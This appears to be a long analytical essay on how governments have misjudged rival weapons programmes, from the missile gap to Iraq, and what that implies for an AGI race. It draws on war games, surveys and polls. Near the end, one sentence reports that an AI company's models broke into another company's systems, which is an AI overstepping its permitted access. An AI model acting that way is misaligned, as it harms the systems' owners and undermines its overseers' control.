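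NSC-68, the strategy paper that Truman's officials wrote in spring 1950, rejected preventive war on practical and moral grounds. It argued that a surprise atomic attack was unlikely to force the Soviet Union to give in, that Soviet armies would probably overrun much of Europe and Asia in reply, and that most Americans would find such a war repugnant. Truman told the country that September that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The idea returned after the Soviet test of August 1953. In a private memorandum the next month, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his government had formally ruled out preventive war.

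These decisions are some comfort to anyone worried about preventive attack over AGI. Leaders who had a terrible weapon and believed that a hostile state was about to gain it considered attacking and declined. But mistaken forecasts may have contributed to their restraint. Attacking was least dangerous before the first Soviet test in August 1949, because the Soviet Union could not yet reply in kind, and most officials then thought they had years left. An accurate forecast in 1947 would have given the advocates of war a better argument.

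### How far the bombs are a guide to AI

The atomic and hydrogen bombs show that governments and scientists can misjudge a race, but not how often they do. Able scientists with every reason to be careful were wrong about Germany for years, and a president committed his country to a design that failed within the year. Two cases are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, and both weapons worked in the end. The cases are also barely separate, because the same few governments and many of the same people took part in both. Fuchs, for example, helped to build the American bomb, assessed German papers for the British and informed the Soviet Union.

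The records also vary in quality. The advisory committee's 1949 report and the American intelligence estimates record what people thought before they knew the outcome. The conversations at Farm Hall and Rotblat's essay came afterwards, when the scientists had reputations to protect or a cause to serve.

A bomb programme leaves different traces from an AI programme. It needs uranium ore and special factories, and a test scatters debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. The Americans learned of the Soviet bomb this way in September 1949. A large data centre is at least as visible as Oak Ridge was, but finding one reveals much less than finding a plant that separates uranium-235. AGI might also arrive without any test that outsiders could detect.

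AI is easier to judge in other ways. The MAUD Committee complained that it could not test the main principle of the bomb on a small scale, so Britain and America had to commit themselves largely on the basis of theory. AI developers build smaller systems first, and a rival can buy access to many of the systems they produce. But AI developers have no equivalent of the critical mass, a single quantity that a laboratory could measure to settle whether the weapon was possible. Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was wrong by a factor of more than seventy, but they knew which number they needed and how to check it.

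## Misread programmes, from the missile gap to Iraq

After 1955 governments had many more rival weapons programmes to assess, and political scientists have tried to count how often those assessments were wrong. In the best-known case, American intelligence expected for almost four years that the Soviet Union would field hundreds of long-range missiles, when it had only a handful.

### The missile gap in figures

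In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. Weeks later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. That December, American intelligence agencies agreed in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in service between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

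In a paper preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), agency official Howard Stoertz called this the greatest overestimate of the period. Later estimates came down in steps.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
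| Actual | 4 launchers at Plesetsk, plus one or two pads at the test range |

The September figure comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. By then the first American spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented. He thought the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, while his colleagues expected 75 to 125 by that date.

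The analysts had been right that the missile worked, but they misjudged what Soviet leaders would choose to do with it. It was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and by September 1961 the analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller model.

Meanwhile President Eisenhower had funded more ICBMs and sped up work on Polaris, the submarine-launched missile. The missile gap in 1961 actually favoured the United States, which had about 60 ICBMs in service at the end of that year and about 200 a year later. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead, planned a far larger force. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missiles.

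### Why the error lasted

In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, dictated a note for the CIA's director to use in briefing Congress. Analysts could monitor test flights of the Soviet ICBM, so they were fairly sure of its range and warhead. Their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and Kent wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the United States had no defence against the missile. The more a weapon frightened the estimates' readers, the more they wanted a figure, even when analysts lacked the evidence for one.

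American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union before the flights ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down, so the absence of launch sites in the photographs proved little. Stoertz recorded that analysts refused to treat a lack of firm evidence of deployment as evidence that there was none, much as Oppenheimer had warned that German ignorance might be feigned. In April 1960, a working group under an Army major reported that the test range was the only operational ICBM site. Later that year, the agencies conceded in a revised *National Intelligence Estimate* that they could not positively identify any other launch site, or any training of ICBM troops.

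So American analysts relied on assumptions where they lacked evidence. They thought ICBMs were so valuable to Soviet strategy that any sensible government in Moscow would build them quickly and steadily. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a later history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, describes a habit of leaning towards the worst plausible case, because underestimating might bring defeat while overestimating would only waste money. Analysts almost never considered that Soviet plans might be partly a reaction to American ones. British intelligence had much the same evidence and estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately, but it did worse on medium-range missiles, which suggests that its assumptions just happened to suit ICBMs.

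Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In November 1959 he claimed that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking him how he could boast like that when the country had so few missiles, and being told that what mattered was what the Americans believed. The bluff worked, and it helped American politicians argue for a build-up that left the Soviet Union far behind. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to offset the American lead.

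Each service's estimate also served its budget interests. The Air Force, which operated American ICBMs, usually argued for a higher figure, while the Army, which competed with it for money, often argued for a lower one. But these interests explain why the estimates differed better than they explain why the agreed figure was wrong. The figure agreed in February 1960 was at least twenty times too high, even though the CIA did not buy missiles.

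After analysts corrected their overestimate of Soviet missile forces, they began to underestimate them. Wohlstetter (1974) compared American defence secretaries' forecasts from the early 1960s onwards with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found most of them too low. The Soviet ICBM force overtook the American one at the end of the decade. Wohlstetter cited this underestimation, which lasted for most of the 1960s, as evidence against the theory that exaggerated fears drive arms races.

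### Whether the gap caused the build-up

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. On this account, the mistaken belief in a missile gap eventually helped produce the Soviet build-up that Americans had feared.

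The dates fit less well. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no sign of a missile gap, but in March Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to build more Minuteman ICBMs. Kennedy settled on about a thousand Minutemen only after the September estimate. David Halberstam, in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), describes a meeting at which White House advisers argued that 450 would be as good as the 950 then proposed. McNamara agreed but wanted 950 anyway, because it was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The Air Force had asked for up to 3,000. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), a history of these decisions, also attributes the final number mainly to bargaining.

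McNamara's officials did have one good reason to keep building missiles. According to the September estimate, the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, and missiles take years to build. A government might reasonably have ordered several hundred as insurance. Ordering a thousand is harder to justify on those grounds, because the officials responsible thought half as many would be enough.

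Stoertz concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. He blamed the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and the public habit of comparing what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build. This conclusion suited the CIA, but the historical record mostly supports it. Eisenhower doubted the gap and resisted the largest demands, yet he too approved a force far bigger than the Soviet one. The false belief started the build-up and made it popular, and the services and Congress kept it going after the belief collapsed. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces arms-race patterns that outlasted the Cold War back to this one scare.

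### Three doubtful technologies

ICBMs worked. In three other cases, governments had to decide how to answer a rival's programme when the technology itself might fail.

On 1 December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber. The aircraft it described was the M-50, an ordinary jet bomber that had yet to fly. A nuclear-powered bomber would carry a reactor in place of most of its fuel and might stay in the air for days. The United States had been trying to develop one since 1946 but had stalled, mainly because the shielding needed to protect the crew was extremely heavy. The programme's supporters in Congress treated the report as proof that the country was falling behind.

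Eisenhower told reporters that no intelligence supported the report of a Soviet nuclear-powered aircraft, and he refused to rush an American one into the air. In March 1961 Kennedy cancelled the American programme, which had cost about $1 billion, in the same message in which he asked for more missiles. The Soviet Union did have a programme, and that year it flew a bomber carrying a working reactor, as the Americans had in the 1950s, but neither country's reactor ever powered an aircraft in flight. The false report probably prolonged an existing project without starting a race. Both presidents had technical advisers who understood why nuclear flight was so difficult and could reason that Soviet engineers faced the same shielding problem.

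The Strategic Defense Initiative reversed the roles, with the Americans announcing a doubtful technology and the Soviet Union deciding how to respond. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. According to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him. Scientists disputed from the start whether anyone could build such a defence. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that it would take a decade or more of research just to learn whether lasers and particle beams could provide it. The US government spent about $30 billion over ten years without producing it.

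Many Americans credit the programme with helping to end the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a challenge it could not meet. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, tested this against official Soviet documents. Soviet leaders were seriously worried, but he found that the programme was not decisive in advancing arms control and even complicated it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, for example, talks on deep cuts in nuclear weapons broke down because Gorbachev wanted the research confined to laboratories and Reagan refused. The two signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles the following year, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to the programme.

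The Soviet Union also did not try to match the American system part for part. Soviet scientists soon concluded that a shield would cost much less to defeat than to build. In an earlier essay, Podvig (2013) described several projects of the mid-1980s to build ICBMs that could get past one. Washington had hoped to convince Moscow that more missiles were a waste of money, but the effort had the opposite effect. Soviet industry also took the opportunity to win support for its own work on missile defence and space weapons, some of which had begun before Reagan's speech.

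No single Soviet belief about feasibility explains all this. Podvig found that the armed forces, the defence industry and the political leadership each saw the programme differently. A state can spend heavily in response to a technology that its own scientists think will fail, because officials fear that parts of it might work or because design bureaus have projects to sell.

The third case concerned AI. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason by applying logical rules to large stores of knowledge, using many processors at once. Its planners hoped the machines would talk with people and translate between languages. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate computing.

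Governments responded quickly. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, which combined about £200 million of public money with £150 million from industry. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency started Strategic Computing and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Its goals included self-driving military vehicles and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. American computer companies also pooled some of their research in a joint venture in Texas.

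The Japanese project cost about $400 million. It produced working parallel computers and some respected research in logic programming, but no machine that could converse or translate as planned. Ordinary commercial computers improved so fast that few people wanted its special hardware, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. Strategic Computing also missed its main goals. Machines now converse and translate well, but by methods that have little to do with the Japanese design. Like Teller's first hydrogen bomb design, the Japanese project pursued a feasible goal by the wrong method.

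This false alarm did little harm, and the funding it prompted paid for useful work on chips and parallel computing. Japan was an American ally, and its rivals feared for their industries rather than their survival. The case is therefore good evidence that an overrated AI programme can lead rivals to start their own, but weak evidence that the result would be dangerous.

### How often intelligence gets it wrong

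Stories like these are memorable partly because somebody blundered. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount tried to be more systematic in a 2014 article examining American intelligence on 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons, from wartime Germany to Iraq in the 1990s. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), put the number of such countries at 25 and reported that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. By 2010 Montgomery's tally was nine overestimates in 16, as Koch reported in *Weapons grade*.

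They traced most of the overestimates to policy. Once a government decides a country is dangerous, analysts find it hard to report that the country's programme is weak. Montgomery's example was North Korea, where warnings of a secret uranium plant grew louder as relations with Washington got worse. He considered those warnings dubious in 2010, but that November North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a modern hall with what its engineers said were 2,000 working centrifuges. A count of errors depends on what the researcher knows about the programmes, and for secret ones this can change after publication.

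Other researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, a political science website, compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War. By his count, British and American estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He considers Iraq in 2003 a major exception.

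Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies count different things. Montgomery and Mount give each country one verdict and include only those suspected of wanting a bomb. A count of individual estimates can include many easy ones, in which analysts correctly report that a country is not pursuing a bomb. Suppose analysts follow 40 countries, 30 of which have no interest in nuclear weapons. If they judge all 30 correctly but misjudge six of the other ten, their overall accuracy is 85 per cent even though they are wrong about most of the countries interested in nuclear weapons.

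*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) helps to reconcile the two. It examines close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966, and finds that nearly 80 per cent of those it could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, an improvement the paper attributes to learning from early failures. Analysts now judging foreign AI programmes are presumably nearer the start of that process, with their early failures still to come.

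*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* scored American, British and West German assessments of the Indian and Argentine nuclear programmes from the 1960s to the 1980s. The agencies habitually exaggerated only when they expected an arms race. An analyst who assumes that one country's programme will provoke its neighbour to start one tends to conclude that the neighbour has a programme before it does. Collecting more information about intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate.

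British forecasts about India show how hard it can be to score intelligence predictions. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but not very useful. Another report that year said policymakers would have six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one, but they received no such warning. British officials could say that they had made an exception for a mere demonstration, which is what India called its test.

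### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Sarah Kreps later argued for a fast and open AI race. The attacks include Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied German scientists, and Iraqi strikes on an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. In other cases, a government considered an attack but held back, as the Soviet Union did when it thought about bombing China in 1969.

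Fuhrmann and Kreps compared these cases statistically with the many pairs of countries in which nobody considered an attack. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign-policy interests diverged and if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. Contrary to what earlier writers had argued, the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept substantial harm from attacking if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

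This supports the claim that beliefs matter, but only indirectly, because the researchers infer what leaders feared from their countries' past wars and types of government. The United States and China fought in Korea, their interests diverge and China is autocratic, so all three conditions hold for an AI race between them. But the study looked at attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so its finding that retaliation does not deter may not hold for two countries that can destroy each other's cities.

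RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006) describes the decision to strike first in terms of how certain the threat is and how much better it is to fight now than later. The three cases below differ most in how certain the threat was.

### China, 1963–1964

Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be one of the worst events of the decade. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was negotiating a test ban in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In a 2000 article based on declassified files, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe plans that ranged from air strikes to sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

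Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking. He said that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, since the United States could destroy China and Chinese leaders knew it. He also argued that an attack would do serious political damage and that China could rebuild, and he doubted that the United States knew where all the important plants were. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, although they remained willing to explore joint action with Moscow.

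The planner's doubts were justified. In late August 1964, analysts saw a test tower in the Chinese desert but judged a test unlikely before the end of the year because they thought China lacked enough plutonium. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October, fuelled by uranium-235. Americans had located the plant that made the uranium but had not expected it to produce bomb material so soon. A raid that concentrated on plutonium might have missed the programme's main source of fuel.

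US officials had little doubt that China was trying to build a bomb, so the threat was fairly certain by the standard of *Striking First*. They disagreed about how much the bomb would benefit China. Kennedy feared it would transform Asia, while those who advised against an attack thought it would change little and turned out to be closer to the truth. The belief that China would gain only modestly kept the United States from attacking, as Fearon's theory would predict.

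### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs and that Israel could not survive them. His officials disagreed about the urgency, and the heads of the foreign intelligence service and military intelligence opposed the raid. French technicians were working at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was to inspect the reactor. To make much plutonium there, Iraq would have had to expel or deceive the technicians and inspectors.

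The raid ended the plutonium route, but its effect on the programme as a whole is disputed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), partly from interviews with Iraqi scientists, that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb without a clear decision or a proper budget. Afterwards Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention and put him to work secretly enriching uranium. Dan Reiter, another critic of the raid, cites an increase in the programme's staff from about 400 to 7,000. Western intelligence missed most of this, and inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

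Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that its secret enrichment methods were slow. Saddam had wanted nuclear weapons before 1981, so he might have ordered the same effort later and had a working reactor as well. The critics have better evidence about what changed inside Iraq after the raid, but neither side can show when Iraq would have built a bomb if the raid had not happened.

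The more useful lesson for an AI race is that attacking a visible programme can lead to a hidden one. The Osirak reactor was above ground, under inspection and dependent on foreign suppliers, while the programme that replaced it was none of these. Sabotaging a visible data centre could likewise persuade a hesitant government to commit to an AI programme and hide its next data centre.

### Iraq, 2003

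American analysts had missed Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s and were determined not to miss another. In an October 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, finding no compelling case that Iraq had restarted the programme. A main piece of evidence was that Iraq had been buying aluminium tubes, but Energy Department experts doubted that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. In March 2003, after three months in Iraq, the nuclear inspectors reported that they had found no evidence of a revived programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later.

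Iraq had in fact ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam had encouraged doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Like Khrushchev, he was bluffing, but he was in a weaker position and his bluff also misled the United States. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory of attacks on ambiguous evidence to the Iraq War.

It is less clear that the error caused the war. The journalist Gareth Porter argues that a policy climate which took Iraqi weapons for granted distorted the estimate. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the analysts had been "dead wrong", but found no sign that officials had pressed them to change their conclusions. Both can be true, since analysts who share their superiors' assumptions can reach the same conclusions without pressure. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said after the invasion that the government had settled on weapons of mass destruction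 as the reason for war because everyone could agree on it. This suggests that some officials wanted the war for other reasons and might have pursued it even with a better estimate, much as McNamara bought his missiles. But Congress and Britain probably would not have gone along with them.

### Which cases get into the record

These histories probably exaggerate how often intelligence fails. Bollfrass points out that parliamentary inquiries and journalists investigate mistakes, so nobody examines the routine correct estimates. Alarms that officials quietly dismissed leave even less of a record, and the nuclear bomber appears in the histories because a magazine published the claim.

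The record of attacks has the opposite bias. It makes striking look safer than it would be in an AI race, because governments attacked Iraq, which could do little in return, and did not attack China or the Soviet Union. Their restraint does not show that they doubted the threat. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, describes a project that compiled histories of eight nuclear programmes, including India's and Pakistan's, and found several cases where policymakers knew enough to act but held back because every option looked bad.

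An attack can also destroy the evidence of whether it was needed. Nobody can learn what Iraq would have done with the Osirak reactor. Investigators could confirm that the United States had misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in 2003 only because the attackers occupied the country and searched it for more than a year. No government could carry out such a search after sabotaging a rival's data centre from a distance.

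## Exercises, surveys and expert forecasts

No leader has yet had to respond to a rival that seems to be on the verge of AGI. Researchers have instead run exercises in which other people respond to imaginary crises, or asked officials and experts what they believe. In one RAND exercise, players who thought that whoever got AGI first would gain an advantage recommended more aggressive action. This fits the claim that beliefs about AI drive arms races, but the players were advising an imaginary president, and they came with their own beliefs rather than being assigned them.

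### Two Moonshots

Players in RAND's exercise Two Moonshots act as senior security advisers to the US president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company claims to have crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. One player, as national security adviser, leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response.

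Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. It belongs to a larger series of exercises, which RAND models on meetings of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group within the National Security Council. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player-hours on the exercises. That is about 13 players a session, so the six runs probably involved about 80 people. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in the *Infinite Potential* report on a later scenario about an AI-generated virus, give a similar ratio of 119 participants in ten runs.

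The players seem to have been divided over whether AGI would give its first owner an advantage and how dangerous it would be. Those who expected such an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Players' views of the advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried less about threats to humanity than about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

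RAND's game-theory model depends on two quantities, the value of being first and the harm from rushing. Participants in the exercise also argued about both, which is mildly reassuring, although RAND wrote the scenario as well as the model.

However, RAND observed the players' beliefs rather than assigning them. A player who already wanted to be tough on China may have adopted a high estimate of the first-mover advantage because it suited that policy, as some participants in the hydrogen bomb debate may have done. To separate cause from effect, RAND could tell half the players that the leader's advantage would last six months and the other half that it would last for decades. With 80 players, about half of whom favoured aggressive action to begin with, the experiment would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least about 30 percentage points. In practice, the difference would have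 to be even larger, because players in the same room influence one another.

Players also get answers from the scenario to some of the questions that a real government would find hardest. They learn from the intelligence reports that China has already decided to race. In RAND's model that would be reason enough to accelerate, but some players still wanted to negotiate, which they could do because the discussion allowed options that the model leaves out. Nobody played China, so they could not find out whether Beijing would have accepted an offer or how it would have reacted to a threat.

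Players still had to judge whether the technical claims were true. A Chinese plan to reach AGI in twelve months is evidence of ambition but does not show that China could do it, and a company that wants government support has a reason to exaggerate. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. The time they thought they had to respond depended on how they defined AGI. Without a way to check the claims, they probably had to rely heavily on what they already believed.

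### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game developed largely by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, has rivals who can respond to one another, whereas Two Moonshots has only one side. In the standard version, two teams play states, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others are doing. Teams can keep some of their moves secret even afterwards. A facilitator then decides what happens.

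*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The preprint (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) lists recurring patterns. Technology companies usually raced, and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time. Races often ended with two national blocs, with the loser using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Agreements to slow down were possible, but teams found it hard to trust one another and deception was common.

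The word "often" is based mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game, decided the outcomes of players' moves and co-wrote the paper. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that all this could push the stories in particular directions. The game is also partly meant to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and a game in which nothing went wrong would have served that purpose less well.

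Most players were already interested in AI. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI risk, and most of the rest involved students, trainees, think tanks or AI companies. At least 21 games took place in Britain, and none of the listed locations was in China. The behaviour of the Chinese teams is therefore mostly evidence of how people in Western countries expect China to behave.

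Some groups played online and others in person, and their expertise ranged from almost none to professional. But the facilitators did not deliberately vary anything to measure its effect, and did not assign players different beliefs about AGI. The rules include a chart of technologies that leads to "radically transformative AI", so players may wonder who will build it first but have little reason to doubt that it can be built. The games therefore cannot show whether doubt about feasibility would prevent a race.

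Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that "see themselves as falling behind" sometimes turn to military action, which suggests that a belief causes the attack. The preprint describes the attacker only as the "loser" of the race, and that government might have judged its position correctly. If it had, the attack would be evidence that an actual shift in power is dangerous, with or without misperception.

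### Why players might be bolder than presidents

Losing teams in Intelligence Rising seem more willing to attack than governments have been in the history of nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but decided against both. One possible explanation is that players lose nothing when an imaginary war goes badly. Another is that they know the game will end that day, whereas a real government still has to deal with its rival the following year. A known end date also undermines restraint in RAND's repeated game.

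Imaginary stakes do not always make people reckless. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied declassified American war games from the Cold War and found that senior players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The taboo against their use evidently carried over into the games. Both players and real leaders may feel no such taboo about sabotaging a data centre.

Games are more useful for discovering moves than for estimating how likely they are. In Intelligence Rising, the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events. A planner who had assumed that a lead would last until a rival repeated the research would learn that theft can end it sooner. Girven makes a similar case for RAND's exercises, which he says are meant to prepare people for crises rather than predict them. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds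 of simulations. A series that large could test the claim much better if RAND recorded each player's beliefs before the discussion started and changed one fact between runs of the same scenario.

### What security professionals believe

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed people closer to real decisions. It invited 350 specialists and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of the respondents, 87 per cent had worked for the US government or still did, typically for about ten years. They included retired generals and former under secretaries.

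The respondents are not a representative sample. IST recruited them through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, which probably favoured people who already thought AI important. All were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. The report's foreword also rests on nearly the same premise as Mitre's testimony, that decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter as much as what it can do. The survey can therefore show what some officials believe, but it does not test whether those beliefs affect policy.

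The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected it in 2032, and 80 per cent expected it by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said AI would never advance from AGI to superintelligence.

Yet when asked to weigh speed against safety, only 29 per cent favoured speed, while 32 per cent favoured safety and 38 per cent chose a balanced approach. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a slight tilt towards caution, but in a sample of this size the gap between speed and safety is about three people. Four-fifths of the group expected AGI within a decade, so if believing that AGI was near were enough to make people want to race, they should have been much keener on speed.

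Respondents who preferred balance might have answered differently if the question had told them what China was doing, for example that Beijing had started a moonshot. The published analysis is also mainly descriptive, so it does not show whether the people who expected AGI soonest were the ones who wanted to hurry.

Fifty-four per cent of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation with China, and 7 per cent thought it would reduce it. The rest were uncertain or said it depended on factors such as who was ahead. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10 per cent were opposed. But respondents rated international coordination last among ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Many apparently wanted agreements but had little faith in them, which is roughly the position of a distrustful player in RAND's coordination game.

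Their estimates of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years varied widely. The median was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Two officials at opposite ends of that range could read the same intelligence about China and reasonably recommend opposite policies.

The report compares each respondent's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance that person would accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions, and 61 per cent of them, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their own limit. The foreword calls this a majority of respondents, but it is less than a third of the full sample. Many of those who did not give two definite answers may have held the same view.

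Several respondents complained that the government lacked the expertise to test AI systems and so depended on what companies told it. One said that companies had an incentive to define AGI in whatever way served them. The players in Two Moonshots faced the same problem when the American company asked for help. If officials take their estimates from companies that would benefit from a race, those estimates could be wrong in the same direction for years.

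The answers may already be out of date. IST stopped collecting them on 15 July, six days before OpenAI published its first account of how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. An official who put the chance of losing control at 15 per cent in May might have given a higher figure in August.

### Talk of a race and public opinion

Experiments can show how talk of a race affects people's preferences, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short article that either urged America to stay ahead, warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or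 appealed to common humanity.

Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. People who had read the warning about war agreed more with cooperation than with investment. But agreement with one statement was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the other (r = −0.05). Many members of the public seem happy to have both racing and cooperation, which strategists treat as opposites.

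Even the comparison group read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of hearing about a race versus not hearing about one. It also took place in 2018, when few Americans had used anything like today's AI.

A 2025 Gallup poll, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership, found similarly mixed views. Eighty per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed AI development, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible. Roughly 80 per cent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The poll did not include a question about whether respondents would give up the rules or the lead if they could not have both.

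Public opinion probably does more to limit what a government can spend or excuse than to determine whether it races. Officials' opinions matter more, but neither Two Moonshots nor the IST survey randomly assigned officials different information to see whether their advice changed.

### When experts expect AGI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find that their respondents' dates are close to those from two well-known sources of forecasts, the AI Futures Project and Metaculus. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models how AI that writes software could speed up AI research. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions and see how they turn out. The researchers take the overlap as a sign that different groups can all foresee a large leap in capability.

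The agreement between the IST survey and Metaculus is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two groups are not independent. More than 93 per cent of the IST respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and many had probably read the same forecasts. The agreement also depends on which Metaculus question is used. The report cites the question about "weakly general" AI, which forecasters in late July 2026 expected to arrive in August 2028, about four years before the IST median. Their date for a stronger system, October 2032, matches the IST median.

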